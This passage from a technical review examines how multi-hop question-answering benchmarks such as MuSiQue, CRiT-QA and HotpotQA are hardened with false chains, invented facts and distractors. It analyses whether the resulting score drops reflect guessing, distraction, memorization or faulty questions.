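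Questions with more hops also tend to have fewer training examples. Only 6% of MuSiQue's training questions have four hops, which may explain why the step-by-step model did worse at that length than a constant success rate per hop would predict. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how language models carry out multi-step reasoning, cites a finding that the data needed to learn k hops without written steps grows exponentially with k. It also cites work showing that a model's number of layers limits how many steps it can do this way. Adding hops could therefore force a model to guess.

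Lengthening the chain also changes the wording of the question. A question with four nested descriptions is hard to parse even for someone who could easily answer each part. MuSiQue limits the total length of the sub-questions to keep the final questions manageable, so only short sub-questions fit into long chains. Its four-hop questions therefore differ from its two-hop questions in more than the number of steps.

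The number of hops can overstate how many steps must be done in order. One four-hop MuSiQue question asks how many Germans live in a former colony, identified only as being on the same continent as Aruba and once governed by the country where Prazeres is located. A reader can find the continent and the country in either order, combine them to get Brazil, and then look up the number of Germans there, so the longest path has only three steps. The same is true of two of MuSiQue's three four-hop question structures.

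Finally, a longer chain changes the text. When the text has a fixed length, as in MuSiQue, extra gold paragraphs replace distractors, so a two-hop question has 18 distractors and a four-hop question has 16. Otherwise, a longer chain usually means more text to read. A fair comparison would extend the same questions hop by hop while keeping the number of competing answers constant.

### More hops and more false chains on CRiT-QA

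CRiT-QA, published in July 2026, does the opposite, because it adds a false chain for every hop. Yun and colleagues report the exact-match scores below. The last column is calculated from them.

| Model | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | Share of two-hop score kept at 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 20.9 | 15.5 | 7.4 | 35% |
| Longchat-13B-16k | 13.8 | 10.1 | 5.9 | 43% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 22.1 | 15.1 | 14.1 | 64% |
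| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 | 56% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 34.8 | 30.1 | 20.5 | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 36.7 | 31.9 | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6 | 38.3 | 31.4 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 45.1 | 40.7 | 91% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.2 | 29.9 | 23.7 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 31.1 | 71% |

Every model does worst on four-hop questions. Yun and colleagues attribute this to the combination of longer chains and a growing number of false chains, and say they designed the difficulty to increase this way. But the design makes it impossible to tell how much each contributes.

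Lengthening the chain also makes guessing hard to distinguish from reasoning. A model that picks one of the chains at random is right a third of the time at two hops and a fifth of the time at four, so its four-hop score is 60% of its two-hop score. Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Mistral-7B keep about the same share of their two-hop scores, so the drop in their scores is not evidence that they were following the chain.

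The stronger models lose surprisingly little accuracy when the chain grows from two hops to four. If the hops were independent and the only source of error, a model's four-hop score would be the square of its two-hop score. For Gemini 2.5 Pro that would be 20%, but it scored 40.7%, and the other nine models also did better than this rule predicts. Many of the two-hop errors must come from something that doesn't grow in proportion to the number of hops, such as exact match rejecting correct answers because of their wording.

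Yun and colleagues also tested two models without the false chains, but report only averages over all lengths. Breaking those results down by number of hops would show how much of the fall remains when the number of false chains is constant. Giving every question the same number of false chains would be an even better test.

### Changing the length without changing the shortcut

Artificial tasks make it easier to separate the effects of chain length and the number of distractors, because a program can set each independently. Saparov and He (2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false questions about simple deductions, in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*. In one example, the text states that each cat is a carnivore, no carnivore is herbivorous, and Fae is a cat. The question is whether Fae is not herbivorous. The generator can lengthen the chain by adding categories between "cat"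 and the property in the question.

A reader may be able to skip the whole reasoning chain, however long it is. If only one rule mentions being herbivorous, the reader can check whether "not" appears in both that rule and the question, or in neither. *Steamroller Problems* (2024) points out that without distractors, counting how often "not" appears is enough to get the answer. In this example, it appears once in the rule and once in the question, so the statement is true. If it appeared only once in total, the statement would be false.

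The same paper varied the chain from one to five hops without distractors and found very little change in accuracy. But adding distractors lowered GPT-3's accuracy from 68.6% to 48.7% on problems whose rules contradict real-world knowledge. That is about what random guessing would achieve, even though the problems with distractors had at most three hops. The model answered without writing out its reasoning.

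This shows that a score on the version without distractors is almost no evidence of deduction, though it doesn't prove that GPT-3 had been counting "not", since the distractors could also have confused it. GPT-4 scored 97.4% without distractors, and a program that only counted the word "not" could have done as well.

Saparov and He added distractor sentences to their own tests to block such shortcuts, and had the models write out their steps. The share of correct answers then agreed fairly well with the share of valid proofs, at least when proofs that skipped a step were counted as valid. The models were good at single deductions but often went wrong when several valid deductions were possible and only one led towards the answer. Distractors that branch off from the true chain can therefore make a task harder even for a model that is reasoning.

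### Guessing among chains in a two-hop task

*How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) keeps every chain at two hops and varies only the number of chains. In a typical prompt, an invented species belongs to a genus, the genus belongs to a family, and the question is which family the species belongs to. Other prompts concern relatives, places, languages or time zones. To add a distractor chain, the program fills the same template with different names and shuffles the statements. The true chain differs only in that it starts from the name in the question.

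With a single chain, Llama-2-7B predicted the right answer. Adding one false chain halved the probability of that answer for all kinds of prompt. With more false chains, the model gave the right answer about the same probability as each wrong one, as the earlier formula for random guessing assumes. On a benchmark with only one chain per text, this model would have appeared capable of two-hop reasoning.

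The researchers then trained the model further on 1,000 prompts, each with one true chain and one false one. Afterwards it usually gave the right answer even with five chains in the text. A shortcut that worked only with two chains would have failed with five, so the model had probably learned to connect the two statements. However, the training and test prompts share their sentence patterns, so the result doesn't show that the skill would transfer to ordinary text.

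To find out what changes during such training, they trained a small three-layer transformer from scratch. Early on, it could tell the end of a chain from a bridge entity because a bridge entity appears in two statements. However, it chose among the ends at random. After about 800 steps, its error fell abruptly. From then on, the first layer linked each name to the one before it, the second used the name in the question to find the bridge entity, and the third used the bridge entity to find the answer.

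Results for larger models varied more. With one false chain, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B. With more false chains, they leaned towards the right answer, but OLMo-7B didn't. All these models had to answer immediately, which is harder than writing down the bridge entity first. The experiment therefore shows how distractors expose guessing, but not how often current models guess when they can reason before answering.

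### When added facts help or merely distract

Extra facts don't always make guessing harder. For *CLUTRR*, Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues (2019) generated short family stories and asked how two of the characters were related. The answer follows from a chain of stated relationships. The generator can add three kinds of unneeded facts: a longer route between people already on the chain, a dead-end chain starting from one of the two people in the question, or relationships among unrelated characters.

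The table shows accuracy in percent on stories with two- and three-fact chains. BiLSTM and BERT-LSTM take the story as text. The graph model receives the relationships directly, so it doesn't have to extract them from text.

| Model and training | No added facts | Longer route | Dead end | Unrelated people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, trained without added facts | 58 | 76 | 70 | 49 |
| BiLSTM, trained with the same kind of facts | – | 67 | 51 | 57 |
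| BERT-LSTM, trained without added facts | 67 | 66 | 55 | 50 |
| BERT-LSTM, trained with the same kind of facts | – | 57 | 53 | 47 |
| Graph model, trained without added facts | 100 | 24 | 51 | 80 |
| Graph model, trained with the same kind of facts | – | 98 | 93 | 96 |

Adding facts that weren't needed to answer the question raised the BiLSTM's accuracy by 12 to 18 points when those facts involved people on the reasoning chain. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the added facts revealed details such as a character's gender, which rules out many possible relationships. Distractors can therefore create new shortcuts, so benchmark builders should retest a limited model after adding them.

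Training on added facts restored the graph model's performance almost completely but didn't consistently help the text models. The graph model's recovery shows that the task was still solvable, so the text models probably had trouble reading the stories. When training and test stories used the same phrasings, the text models were competitive with the graph model.

The team also trained models on short chains and tested them on chains of up to ten facts. Every model's accuracy fell steadily as the chains got longer. Adding four-fact stories to the training data improved results on longer chains, so part of the fall came from unfamiliarity with the length. Crowd workers with limited time also did worse on longer chains, getting more than 70% right on chains of up to three facts and 40% to 50% on longer ones. Trained annotators with unlimited time got everything right.

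In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave models arithmetic problems, varying both the number of steps (two to five) and the number of irrelevant quantities (one to 15). A model got credit only if every step it wrote was correct, so guessing can't have contributed much to the scores. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43% with one irrelevant quantity to 19% with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. These drops must therefore reflect real difficulty with the task.

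The paper concludes that distractors do more harm in longer chains. It describes the error rate as proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors, and reports that δ rises from 0.11 at two steps to 0.49 at five for Grok-3-Beta. A δ of 0.49 implies that the error rate nearly quadruples between one distractor and 15, but Grok's rose only from 57% to 81%, so that value can't hold over the whole range. The conclusion may still be right, but this formula is weak evidence for it.

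Longer chains and more distractors can lower the score even of a model that isn't guessing. This could also explain the drop in scores on CRiT-QA, so without a limited model for comparison, the drop is weak evidence of how guessable the questions are.

Models trained on problems of two to seven steps did much worse on longer test problems. Training with many distractors made models more accurate, including on problems unlike those they had trained on.

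### Adding a step that changes the answer

The builder can also add a hop whose answer doesn't appear in the text. Schnitzler and colleagues did this in MoreHopQA, which extends two-hop questions from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. One original question asks for the date of birth of Louis XIV's father, and the answer, 27 September 1601, is in the paragraph on Louis XIII. The new question asks for the date three weeks later, so the reader has to work out 18 October 1601.

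The team wrote 97 templates for such additions. Some require arithmetic, and others require general knowledge or operations on letters, such as finding the last letter of someone's first name. The team generated 4,487 new questions from 462 original ones and had people check 1,408 of them. The checkers accepted 919 as they were, corrected 408 and found serious problems in 81. The final dataset has 1,118 checked questions.

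With the added step, a reader that matches the answer type and copies a date from the text is always wrong. But it can still guess the father's date of birth and add three weeks, because the text about the two kings gives only two dates of birth and the reader can rule out Louis XIV's.

Suppose a model guesses the original answer correctly with probability r, reaches it by reasoning with probability p², and does the added step correctly with probability s. Guessing then succeeds on the longer question with probability rs, and reasoning with probability p²s. The added step multiplies both probabilities by s, so if guessing was the better strategy before, it still is. To change that, the builder has to add competing answers to the original question.

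Schnitzler and colleagues tested for shortcuts by giving Llama-3-8B only two words of each question, such as "how many". It scored 7.4 exact match on the original questions and 1.9 on the new ones. They take this as a sign that simple tricks can't solve most of the questions. But the two words leave out the added step, such as adding three weeks, so the model would fail even if the original answer were easy to guess. A better test would supply the whole question and remove the paragraph needed for the first hop.

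Some of the new answers may also be easy to guess by chance. Of the 1,118 questions, 663 have a number as the answer, and many templates require counting things such as the letters in a name. These counts fall within a small range, so they are much easier to guess than a full date.

The extra step makes the questions harder. GPT-4's best exact-match score on 150 of the new questions was 73.3, compared with an average of 84.3 for people. Its score dropped by up to 26 points from the original questions, and Mistral-7B's dropped by up to 53.8. Some of this loss comes from the added step itself, because the models also did poorly when they were given the original answer and only had to do that step, such as finding the date three weeks after 27 September 1601. In 17.9% of cases, Llama-3-70B failed every version of the question that included the added step, and GPT-4 did so in 8%.

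## Testing large language models with false chains and altered facts

Unlike the models of 2019, large language models are usually tested on HotpotQA without being trained on it first. They have had less chance to learn what its distractors look like, but their training data probably included the Wikipedia articles that contain the answers, and perhaps the published questions too. Benchmark builders therefore have less reason to worry about shortcuts specific to one dataset than they did in 2019, and more reason to worry about models recalling answers from training.

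### False chains on HotpotQA

Bhuiya and colleagues first tried AddDoc, which adds near copies of the answer paragraph with a different title and answer. It did not lower F1 for any of the three open language models they tested. On 2,000 questions, F1 rose from 50.3 to 51.7 for Llama-2-13B and from 53.9 to 54.6 for Llama-2-70B, and stayed at 58.0 for Mixtral-8x7B.

They infer that language models use subtler shortcuts than word matching. The result has other possible explanations. Much of the damage AddDoc did in 2019 came from replacing distractors that the earlier models had trained on, and the language models had no such training. The language models may also have memorized that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai. Finally, AddDoc's paragraphs have no connection to the first hop, so a model that does both hops can ignore them.

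Bhuiya and colleagues therefore wrote distractors that do connect. One HotpotQA question asks how many people can sit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. Their program builds a false chain for it in four steps:

1. It takes the two sub-questions, which ask where the team played its home games and how many people the Androscoggin Bank Colisée can seat.
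2. It finds what the first sub-question asks for ("arena") and picks a detail that describes something else, in this case the word "home".
3. It replaces that detail with a plausible alternative suggested by a language model, "playoff". If the detail is a name, GPT-4 invents another name of the same type.
4. It gives GPT-4 the altered first sub-question, along with the second sub-question with the arena's name blanked out. GPT-4 invents answers to both and writes a paragraph for each.

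One of the new paragraphs has the Maineiacs playing playoff games at the Maple Leaf Arena, and the other gives that arena room for 4,500 spectators. They replace two of the eight distractors. The right answer is still 3,677, the number of seats in the Colisée, but a reader now has to notice that the question is about home games. (The example isn't perfect, since a playoff game can also be a home game.)

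The table shows F1 before and after the change, and the points lost under different conditions. In the linked condition, the false paragraphs form complete chains. In the unlinked condition, half of them answer an altered first sub-question and half an altered second one, but they don't combine into complete chains. In the last column, all of them answer second sub-questions. Longformer is the only model in the table trained on HotpotQA.

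| Model | F1, all conditions | Two false paragraphs | Four false paragraphs | Linked | Unlinked | Second hop only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 45.8 → 33.8 | −11 | −15 | −15 | −7 | −8 |
| Llama-2-70B | 67.7 → 53.2 | −12 | −21 | −16 | −13 | −10 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 68.1 → 48.4 | −18 | −25 | −21 | −17 | −16 |
| GPT-3.5 | 77.2 → 52.7 | −21 | −35 | −24 | −25 | −16 |
| Longformer | 82.1 → 62.2 | −15 | −34 | −18 | −23 | −24 |

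Every model's score fell more with four false paragraphs than with two. GPT-4, tested on 250 questions with linked paragraphs, fell less than the other models, from 87.1 to 79.9 with two and from 91.1 to 77.0 with four. More elaborate prompting helped little. In one condition, sampling several answers and taking the most common one reduced Llama-2-13B's loss from 19 points to 16.

The last three columns give more evidence of how the models were answering. A model that skips the first hop and looks for a seating capacity should lose the most points in the last column, because every false paragraph there offers a competing answer, while only half do in the other two. Longformer fits this description fairly well, losing 24 points in that column and 18 to linked chains. All four language models showed the opposite pattern, losing more to linked chains than to second-hop paragraphs alone.

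GPT-3.5 lost 25 points with unlinked paragraphs but only 16 when all of them concerned the second hop, so the false paragraphs about the first hop must have caused much of the larger drop. They would not have affected a model that ignored the first hop. The columns cover different questions, so small differences mean little, but overall these results suggest that the language models were following links between paragraphs and sometimes followed the wrong ones.

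Newer models perform much better on these chains. Tao and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 300 of Bhuiya's questions, each with two linked false paragraphs. The models averaged 87.8% accuracy, higher than their 81.2% on a different sample of ordinary HotpotQA questions. When the researchers removed one of the gold paragraphs, the models still correctly answered about half of the questions they had gotten right before.

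Memorization may explain many of the cases in which false chains fail to mislead a model, because the true chain still contains real facts. A model that has memorized the Colisée's seating capacity can rule out the Maple Leaf Arena without checking which games the team played at each arena. Adding false chains around real facts is therefore a weak test of any model trained on the sources.

### Replacing real names with invented ones

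GPT-6.1 Sol answered nine out of ten HotpotQA bridge questions without being given any text, but it may not have reasoned through both hops to do so. Pan and colleagues describe experiments showing that models can store a direct association between the first and last entities in a chain and skip the bridge entity. When researchers removed the questions that allowed this, performance dropped by nearly a factor of three.

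If a benchmark removes the questions that models can answer without the text, fewer questions remain with each new generation of models. This filtering may also miss facts that a model recognises in a paragraph but can't recall when asked. Using invented facts avoids both problems.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *CofCA*, applied this idea to multi-hop questions. They had a language model replace the names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording, and people checked the results. A language model then wrote a two-hop, a three-hop and a four-hop question for each passage, along with their sub-questions.

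GPT-4 scored 69.9 exact match (EM) on a sample of HotpotQA, but 53.1 on CofCA's two-hop questions and 42.3 on its four-hop ones. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 72.2, 59.4 and 50.7 on the same three sets. Wu and colleagues conclude that memory inflates scores on the older datasets.

The comparison doesn't establish that, because the two sets contain different questions. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) point out in *MemoReason* that this difference alone could explain the whole gap. A second experiment in *CofCA* is a fairer test because it starts from HotpotQA's own passages. GPT-4's score fell from 71.4 EM to 65.6 after the names changed, and to 63.5 after the translation. The total loss is about 8 points instead of 17, and about 2 of the 8 came from the translation, which wasn't meant to change any facts.

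Wu and colleagues also report that GPT-4 followed the correct reasoning chain on only 36.3% of the two-hop questions, a figure that counts every wrong answer as a failure. GPT-4 answered 44.3% of the questions correctly in this test, so it also got both sub-questions right in about four-fifths of those cases. For GPT-3.5, the share was 43%.

Tighidet and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the names, numbers and dates. They took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, wrote 12 questions about each and made ten invented versions of every article. Rules kept each version consistent. For example, the dead and injured still added up to the number of casualties. The nine models they tested lost between 1.3 and 5.3 points on the invented versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%. The losses were larger, at 6.5 to 8.1 points, on questions that required reasoning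 and whose answers changed with the names.

Only 1% to 3% of the models' wrong answers to these reasoning questions matched the answer in the real article, so the models rarely gave the remembered answer. Familiar names seem to make a text easier to work with, but the experiment doesn't show how. Each question concerned a single article with no added distractors, so this is evidence about memory and not about choosing between chains.

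These losses are small compared with the scores that models reach without any text. A current model could apparently also use the text to answer most of the questions it could answer from memory. Memory therefore raises high scores less than it weakens them as evidence that a model used the text.

Changing only some of the names in a text can lower a model's accuracy more than changing all of them. When Tighidet and colleagues replaced a growing share of the names and numbers in an article, accuracy fell until about half were new, then partly recovered. A half-altered text makes false statements about things covered in the model's training data, which a fully altered text avoids by describing only unfamiliar ones.

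### CRiT-QA: altered facts and false chains together

CRiT-QA combines the two methods. Yun and colleagues start with a MuSiQue question, its sub-questions and its gold paragraphs. A language model turns the sub-questions into a chain of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. It replaces every object with an invented one and uses the new one in any later hop that depends on it. Then it rewrites the gold paragraphs to match but leaves the question unchanged.

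Next, the language model writes one false chain for each hop. Each false chain departs from the correct chain at its hop by using a different relation, then continues to a wrong answer of the right type. For the question about who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*, the altered text would name an invented distributor and an invented founder. One false chain might go from the film to a company that financed it, then to that company's founder. The other might keep the invented distributor but end with the person who later bought it.

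The model writes a short paragraph for each new fact in the false chains. These paragraphs and the rewritten gold ones make up the whole text. This procedure implies three false paragraphs for a two-hop question, so the reader would get five paragraphs instead of MuSiQue's usual 20.

The table gives EM scores for the ten models.

| Model | CRiT-QA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
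| LLaMA-3-8B | 16.9 | 24.7 | 35.1 | 38.5 |
| Longchat-13B-16k | 11.1 | 18.5 | 26.9 | 30.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 18.6 | 27.5 | 35.4 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3 | 35.0 | 42.8 | 52.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 30.9 | 39.7 | 50.0 | 57.3 |
| GPT-4o | 39.6 | 47.7 | 68.7 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.3 | 55.6 | 71.5 | 66.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3 | 59.1 | 73.5 | 66.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 48.4 | 58.1 | 59.1 |
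| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.3 | 54.9 | 68.6 | 64.2 |

CRiT-QA reuses MuSiQue's questions, so the MuSiQue column is the relevant comparison. Every model scored 7 to 18 points lower on CRiT-QA. Stronger models didn't always have smaller drops. GPT-4o lost 8 points, but the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 15.

Yun and colleagues added the changes one at a time for two models to find out what caused the drop. The scores are again EM.

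| What the model gets | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Question and original gold paragraphs | 35.0 | 59.1 |
| Question and altered gold paragraphs | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| Question, altered gold paragraphs and false chains | 19.3 | 47.7 |
| Question only | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Altering the facts lowered Qwen's score by 10.2 points and Gemini's by 8.2. Adding the false chains lowered them by a further 5.5 and 3.1 points. On these figures, the altered facts caused most of the drop, although the false chains are what should stop a model from skipping hops.

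Gemini's total is 47.7 in this table but 44.3 in the main table, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The 44.3 belongs to the main results, because Gemini's scores by number of hops (44.9, 45.1 and 40.7) are all below 47.7 and so can't average to it. Weighted by the number of two-, three- and four-hop questions in MuSiQue's development set, they average 44.27, which rounds to 44.3. Gemini's F1 is also higher in this table, so a misprint is unlikely and the 47.7 probably comes from a separate run.

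The estimated effect of the false chains on Gemini depends on which total goes with the 50.9 for altered facts. If it is 44.3, the false chains lower Gemini's score by 6.6 points, more than they lower Qwen's. If all of the second table comes from one run, the drop is 3.1 points. Until someone repeats the test, it's safest to say that the false chains lower Gemini's score by between 3 and 7 points.

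The first row is supposed to show scores with only the gold paragraphs, yet both models' scores are identical to their MuSiQue scores in the main table. If those scores were measured with MuSiQue's usual 20 paragraphs, the second row both alters the facts and removes the distractors. The altered facts would then have lowered scores by more than 8 to 10 points.

The zeros in the last row are evidence that no model can recall the invented answers, but memory may still affect the results. Because the question keeps its real names, the altered text contradicts what a model may know about them. A model that answers with the real founder of *UHF*'s distributor gets no credit. In the *MemoReason* experiment, models had the most trouble with this half-altered condition.

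Models seem to lose less accuracy when the names in the question are replaced too, judging by the small drops that Tao and colleagues found, though their models and texts differ from CRiT-QA's. A benchmark builder who wants to measure reasoning, rather than whether a model follows a text that contradicts known facts, should still invent the names in the question too and count how many wrong answers match the original answer.

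### Distraction or earlier guessing

Yun and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that models had been relying on memory and shortcuts. But here too, the false chains might instead have misled models that had been reasoning correctly.

The size of the drop limits how many correct answers could have been guesses. Given MuSiQue's mix of chain lengths, a model that picked one of CRiT-QA's chains at random would be right 28% of the time. If every answer lost to the false chains was a random guess, then guesses made up about 31% of Qwen's correct answers before the false chains were added, and 9% or 18% of Gemini's, depending on which total is right. The true shares are lower if distraction caused some of the loss.

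Guessing could succeed more often if the guesser can tell the true chain from the false ones. The gold paragraphs in CRiT-QA are rewritten Wikipedia text, while the false ones are short passages written from scratch. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that models might exploit such differences in style.

A model's answer probabilities are better evidence than its wrong answers of whether it is guessing or reasoning. Jiang and Bansal tested a one-hop model on AddDoc before training it on altered paragraphs, and found that 96.3% of its wrong answers included text from an altered paragraph. A guesser would choose those answers, but so would a reasoner who made a mistake along the way. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Llama-2-7B gave the ends of the true and false chains about equal probability, as a guesser would. A reasoner who is only sometimes confused should still prefer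 the right one on average.

Researchers could learn more from CRiT-QA than its authors have reported. Each false chain departs from the true one at a known hop, so they could count how often models give each false chain's answer. A model that looks only at the type of the answer would choose among these answers about equally often, but one that confuses financing a film with distributing it would favour the answer from the chain that departs at the hop involving that relation.

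The best way to separate guessing from distraction is to remove evidence before adding the false chains, and to test the model on the same questions in every version. Every version should use invented facts so that the model can't answer from memory.

| Version of the text | Model that skips the first hop | Model that reasons but is easily distracted |
|---|---|---|
| True chain only | Right | Right |
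| True chain without its first hop | Right | Wrong |
| True chain with neutral text added | Right | Right |
| True chain with false chains added | Right by chance | Sometimes wrong |

The tester then looks at the questions that a model answered correctly with the true chain alone but got wrong with the false chains. If the model also answered them correctly without the first hop, it probably guessed. If it needed the first hop, the false chains distracted it. The neutral text shows whether longer text alone is enough to cause the errors.

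Tao and colleagues came closest to this with the 73 questions described earlier. False chains made the current models depend much more on each hop's evidence but lowered their accuracy by only ten points. So these models could often answer without the evidence for a hop, but they usually used it when the false chains made it necessary. Their answers without the false chains could have come from a shortcut even though the models were able to reason.

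High dependence on the evidence isn't enough on its own, because a guesser can show it too. On a two-hop question with two false chains, a model that picks at random would be right a third of the time after the first hop is removed and never after the statement of the answer is removed, so it would fail after 83% of the removals. The current models failed after 91%. Unlike a guesser, they also answered 83% of the full questions correctly, when a random choice would be right a third of the time at best.

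Tao and colleagues report averages for each version and don't follow individual questions across them, so we can't say how many of the ten points came from distraction.

### Models released in 2026

Newer models lose much less accuracy than earlier ones when questions contain invented names and false chains. On 790 such MuSiQue questions, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 5 points lower than on the original questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash 8 points lower and Qwen 3.7 Max 18 points lower. Their scores ranged from 68.5% to 83.5%. The six earlier models, each tested on 305 to 353 of the questions, fell from an average of 57.9% to 18.2%. GPT-4o fell from 62.6% to 17.8%, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 from 79.3% to 31.5%.

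False chains still cause most errors. Between 64% and 70% of the three current models' wrong answers exactly matched the answer at the end of a false chain. The true share is probably higher, because this count leaves out matching answers that were worded differently.

False chains that closely imitate the true one lower accuracy more than looser imitations do, mainly in older models. Tao and colleagues compared the two kinds in the 73-question experiment. The strict kind changes one relation, such as translating a manuscript instead of writing it, and keeps the rest of the chain as close to the true one as possible. The loose kind allows the change to come later and may leave a chain incomplete. Strict chains lowered the earlier models' average accuracy from 58.8% to 25.3%, and loose ones lowered it to 34.2%. The current models' accuracy fell from 93.0% to 87.9% with strict chains and 89.8%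 with loose ones.

FalseCoTQA, a 2025 dataset that adds false chains to MuSiQue questions, is still difficult for current models. The same three current models averaged 63.8% on 300 of its questions, compared with 87.4% on ordinary MuSiQue. The samples differ, and nobody has shown how much of the gap comes from faulty questions.

Long texts also remain hard for most models. Tao and colleagues spread invented true and false chains through documents of 11,000 to 575,000 tokens and tested 16 models on 216 questions. Claude Opus 5 answered 82.6% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 64.5%. The other 14 scored between 26% and 55%, including the three that had done well on the shorter texts. When the models chose from four answers, three of which were the ends of false chains, Claude Opus 5 scored 94.4% and Qwen 3.7 Max scored 35.2%, not far above the 25% expected from chance.

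The long documents have no version without false chains, so these scores can't separate the effect of the competing answers from the difficulty of finding the evidence. Three of the models also took the removal test, and nearly all of their correct answers (96.5% to 98.1%) depended on the evidence for each hop. But those models answered only 27% to 41% of the questions correctly, and the test does little to explain why they got the rest wrong.

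## Checking that a hardened dataset is still answerable and correctly labelled

Scores can fall after hardening because models make fewer lucky guesses, or because the new text has left some questions with two right answers or none. Testing a limited model doesn't distinguish these causes, because broken questions lower its score too, so the builder also has to check the questions themselves.

### Distractors that create a second right answer

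A reader who checks every condition in the question must be able to rule out the competing answer. One question that Bhuiya and colleagues altered asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and the answer is Adam Dawes. The false chain describes *Road Blaster*, another vehicular combat game from 1983, and credits its 2003 remake to Jonathan Fields. Fields is wrong because Atari, not Bally Midway, developed *Road Blaster*. If the false paragraph had left out the developer, Fields would have been a defensible answer.

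The team read all 132 false chains that it had made by changing an ordinary word, and discarded 13 (10%) because at least one paragraph contradicted the gold paragraphs or the answer. It found no contradictions in a random sample of 100 of the 547 chains made by changing a name. Different names usually refer to different things, but different words can describe the same thing. For example, a playoff game can also be a home game.

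Jiang and Bansal read 50 AddDoc examples and found no contradictions either. They worried that an altered copy might still connect to the other gold paragraph through something other than the titles their program replaces. But finding no faults in 50 examples is compatible with a true rate of up to 6%, and finding none in 100 with a rate of up to 3%.

CRiT-QA has had much less checking. The paper reports no human check of the questions or the false chains. Yun and colleagues take the models' scores of zero without any text as confirmation of the dataset's integrity, but models without the text would also score zero on a question that had a wrong reference answer, or two right answers in its text.

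Such a check matters here because each false chain is made by changing a relation in the true one. If a question asks which company distributed a film, and a false chain says that another company released it, a reader could defend either answer. Faulty rewriting could also partly explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored low even without the false chains (50.9 EM and 62.0 F1), although strict marking and conflict with remembered facts probably explain some of it. Reading the questions that a strong model fails without the false chains is a quick way to find out.

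Tao and colleagues also discard false chains that make a description in the question ambiguous. In their example, the question is about a manuscript written by Evan Hale's son. A manuscript by Hale's nephew is a safe distractor, but a second manuscript by the son may not be, because "the manuscript by his son" could then mean either one. Their annotators checked whether the true chain still matched the question and whether any false statement also satisfied it.

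### Whether people can still answer

Trivedi and colleagues tested one group of crowd workers on a mix of 125 questions from each of three datasets, and collected three answers to every question. The workers saw all the paragraphs and could search and sort them. The table gives F1 scores.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common of the three answers | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
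| Best of the three answers | 91.8 | 89.0 | 88.6 |

People did slightly worse on MuSiQue, but with 125 questions per dataset the difference could be due to chance. The best models in the same study scored below people by 10 points on HotpotQA, 3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 28 on MuSiQue.

The human scores aren't a ceiling, as the second row shows. They may also be slightly too high, because the team kept only the 7 of 15 workers who had scored above 75 on every dataset in a trial. This excluded careless readers, but also people who had good reasons to disagree with the reference answers.

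A comparison across datasets can't show what hardening did to a particular question. Bhuiya and colleagues came closer to showing this by giving five people 49 of their altered questions. Each question came with the relevant sentences from the gold and false paragraphs and four or five answer options. The participants got 70.6% right on average, and combining their answers by a voting rule raised this to 84.6%. For each of five questions, two of the five participants reported a contradiction, and the team agreed in one case.

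They conclude that the false paragraphs don't trouble people. The study can't establish this, because no group answered the same questions with only the gold sentences. The wrong answers might come from the distractors, from faults in HotpotQA or from inattention. The scoring also counted an answer as wrong whenever the participant reported a contradiction. A better design would have two groups, each seeing half of the questions in their original form and the other half hardened, with the halves swapped between groups. Nobody would see a question twice, and a more careful group would raise both scores equally.

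Datasets with unanswerable questions also need their answerability labels checked. For MuSiQue-Full, one of the authors judged whether 50 texts contained enough information to answer their questions, and agreed with the label in 45 cases. If 10% of labels were wrong and the errors were independent, 19% of the pairs would contain at least one wrong label, and a perfect reader would score only about 81 on pairs. Some of the five disagreements may have been the judge's own mistakes, so the highest achievable score could be above 81.

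### Wrong reference answers and strict marking

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, 2025) re-examined 250 HotpotQA questions, along with samples from 14 other benchmarks. They gave each question to several language models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed 66 of the HotpotQA questions as badly written or too open-ended, and found that six others had wrong reference answers.

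The team attributed 91% of the models' errors on the original 250 questions to faults in the benchmark. The 24 models averaged 2.3 errors on the 184 questions that remained, which implies about 26 errors on the original set. A perfect reader would therefore have scored only about 90% on that set, even though the team used GPT-4o to accept correct answers that were worded differently.

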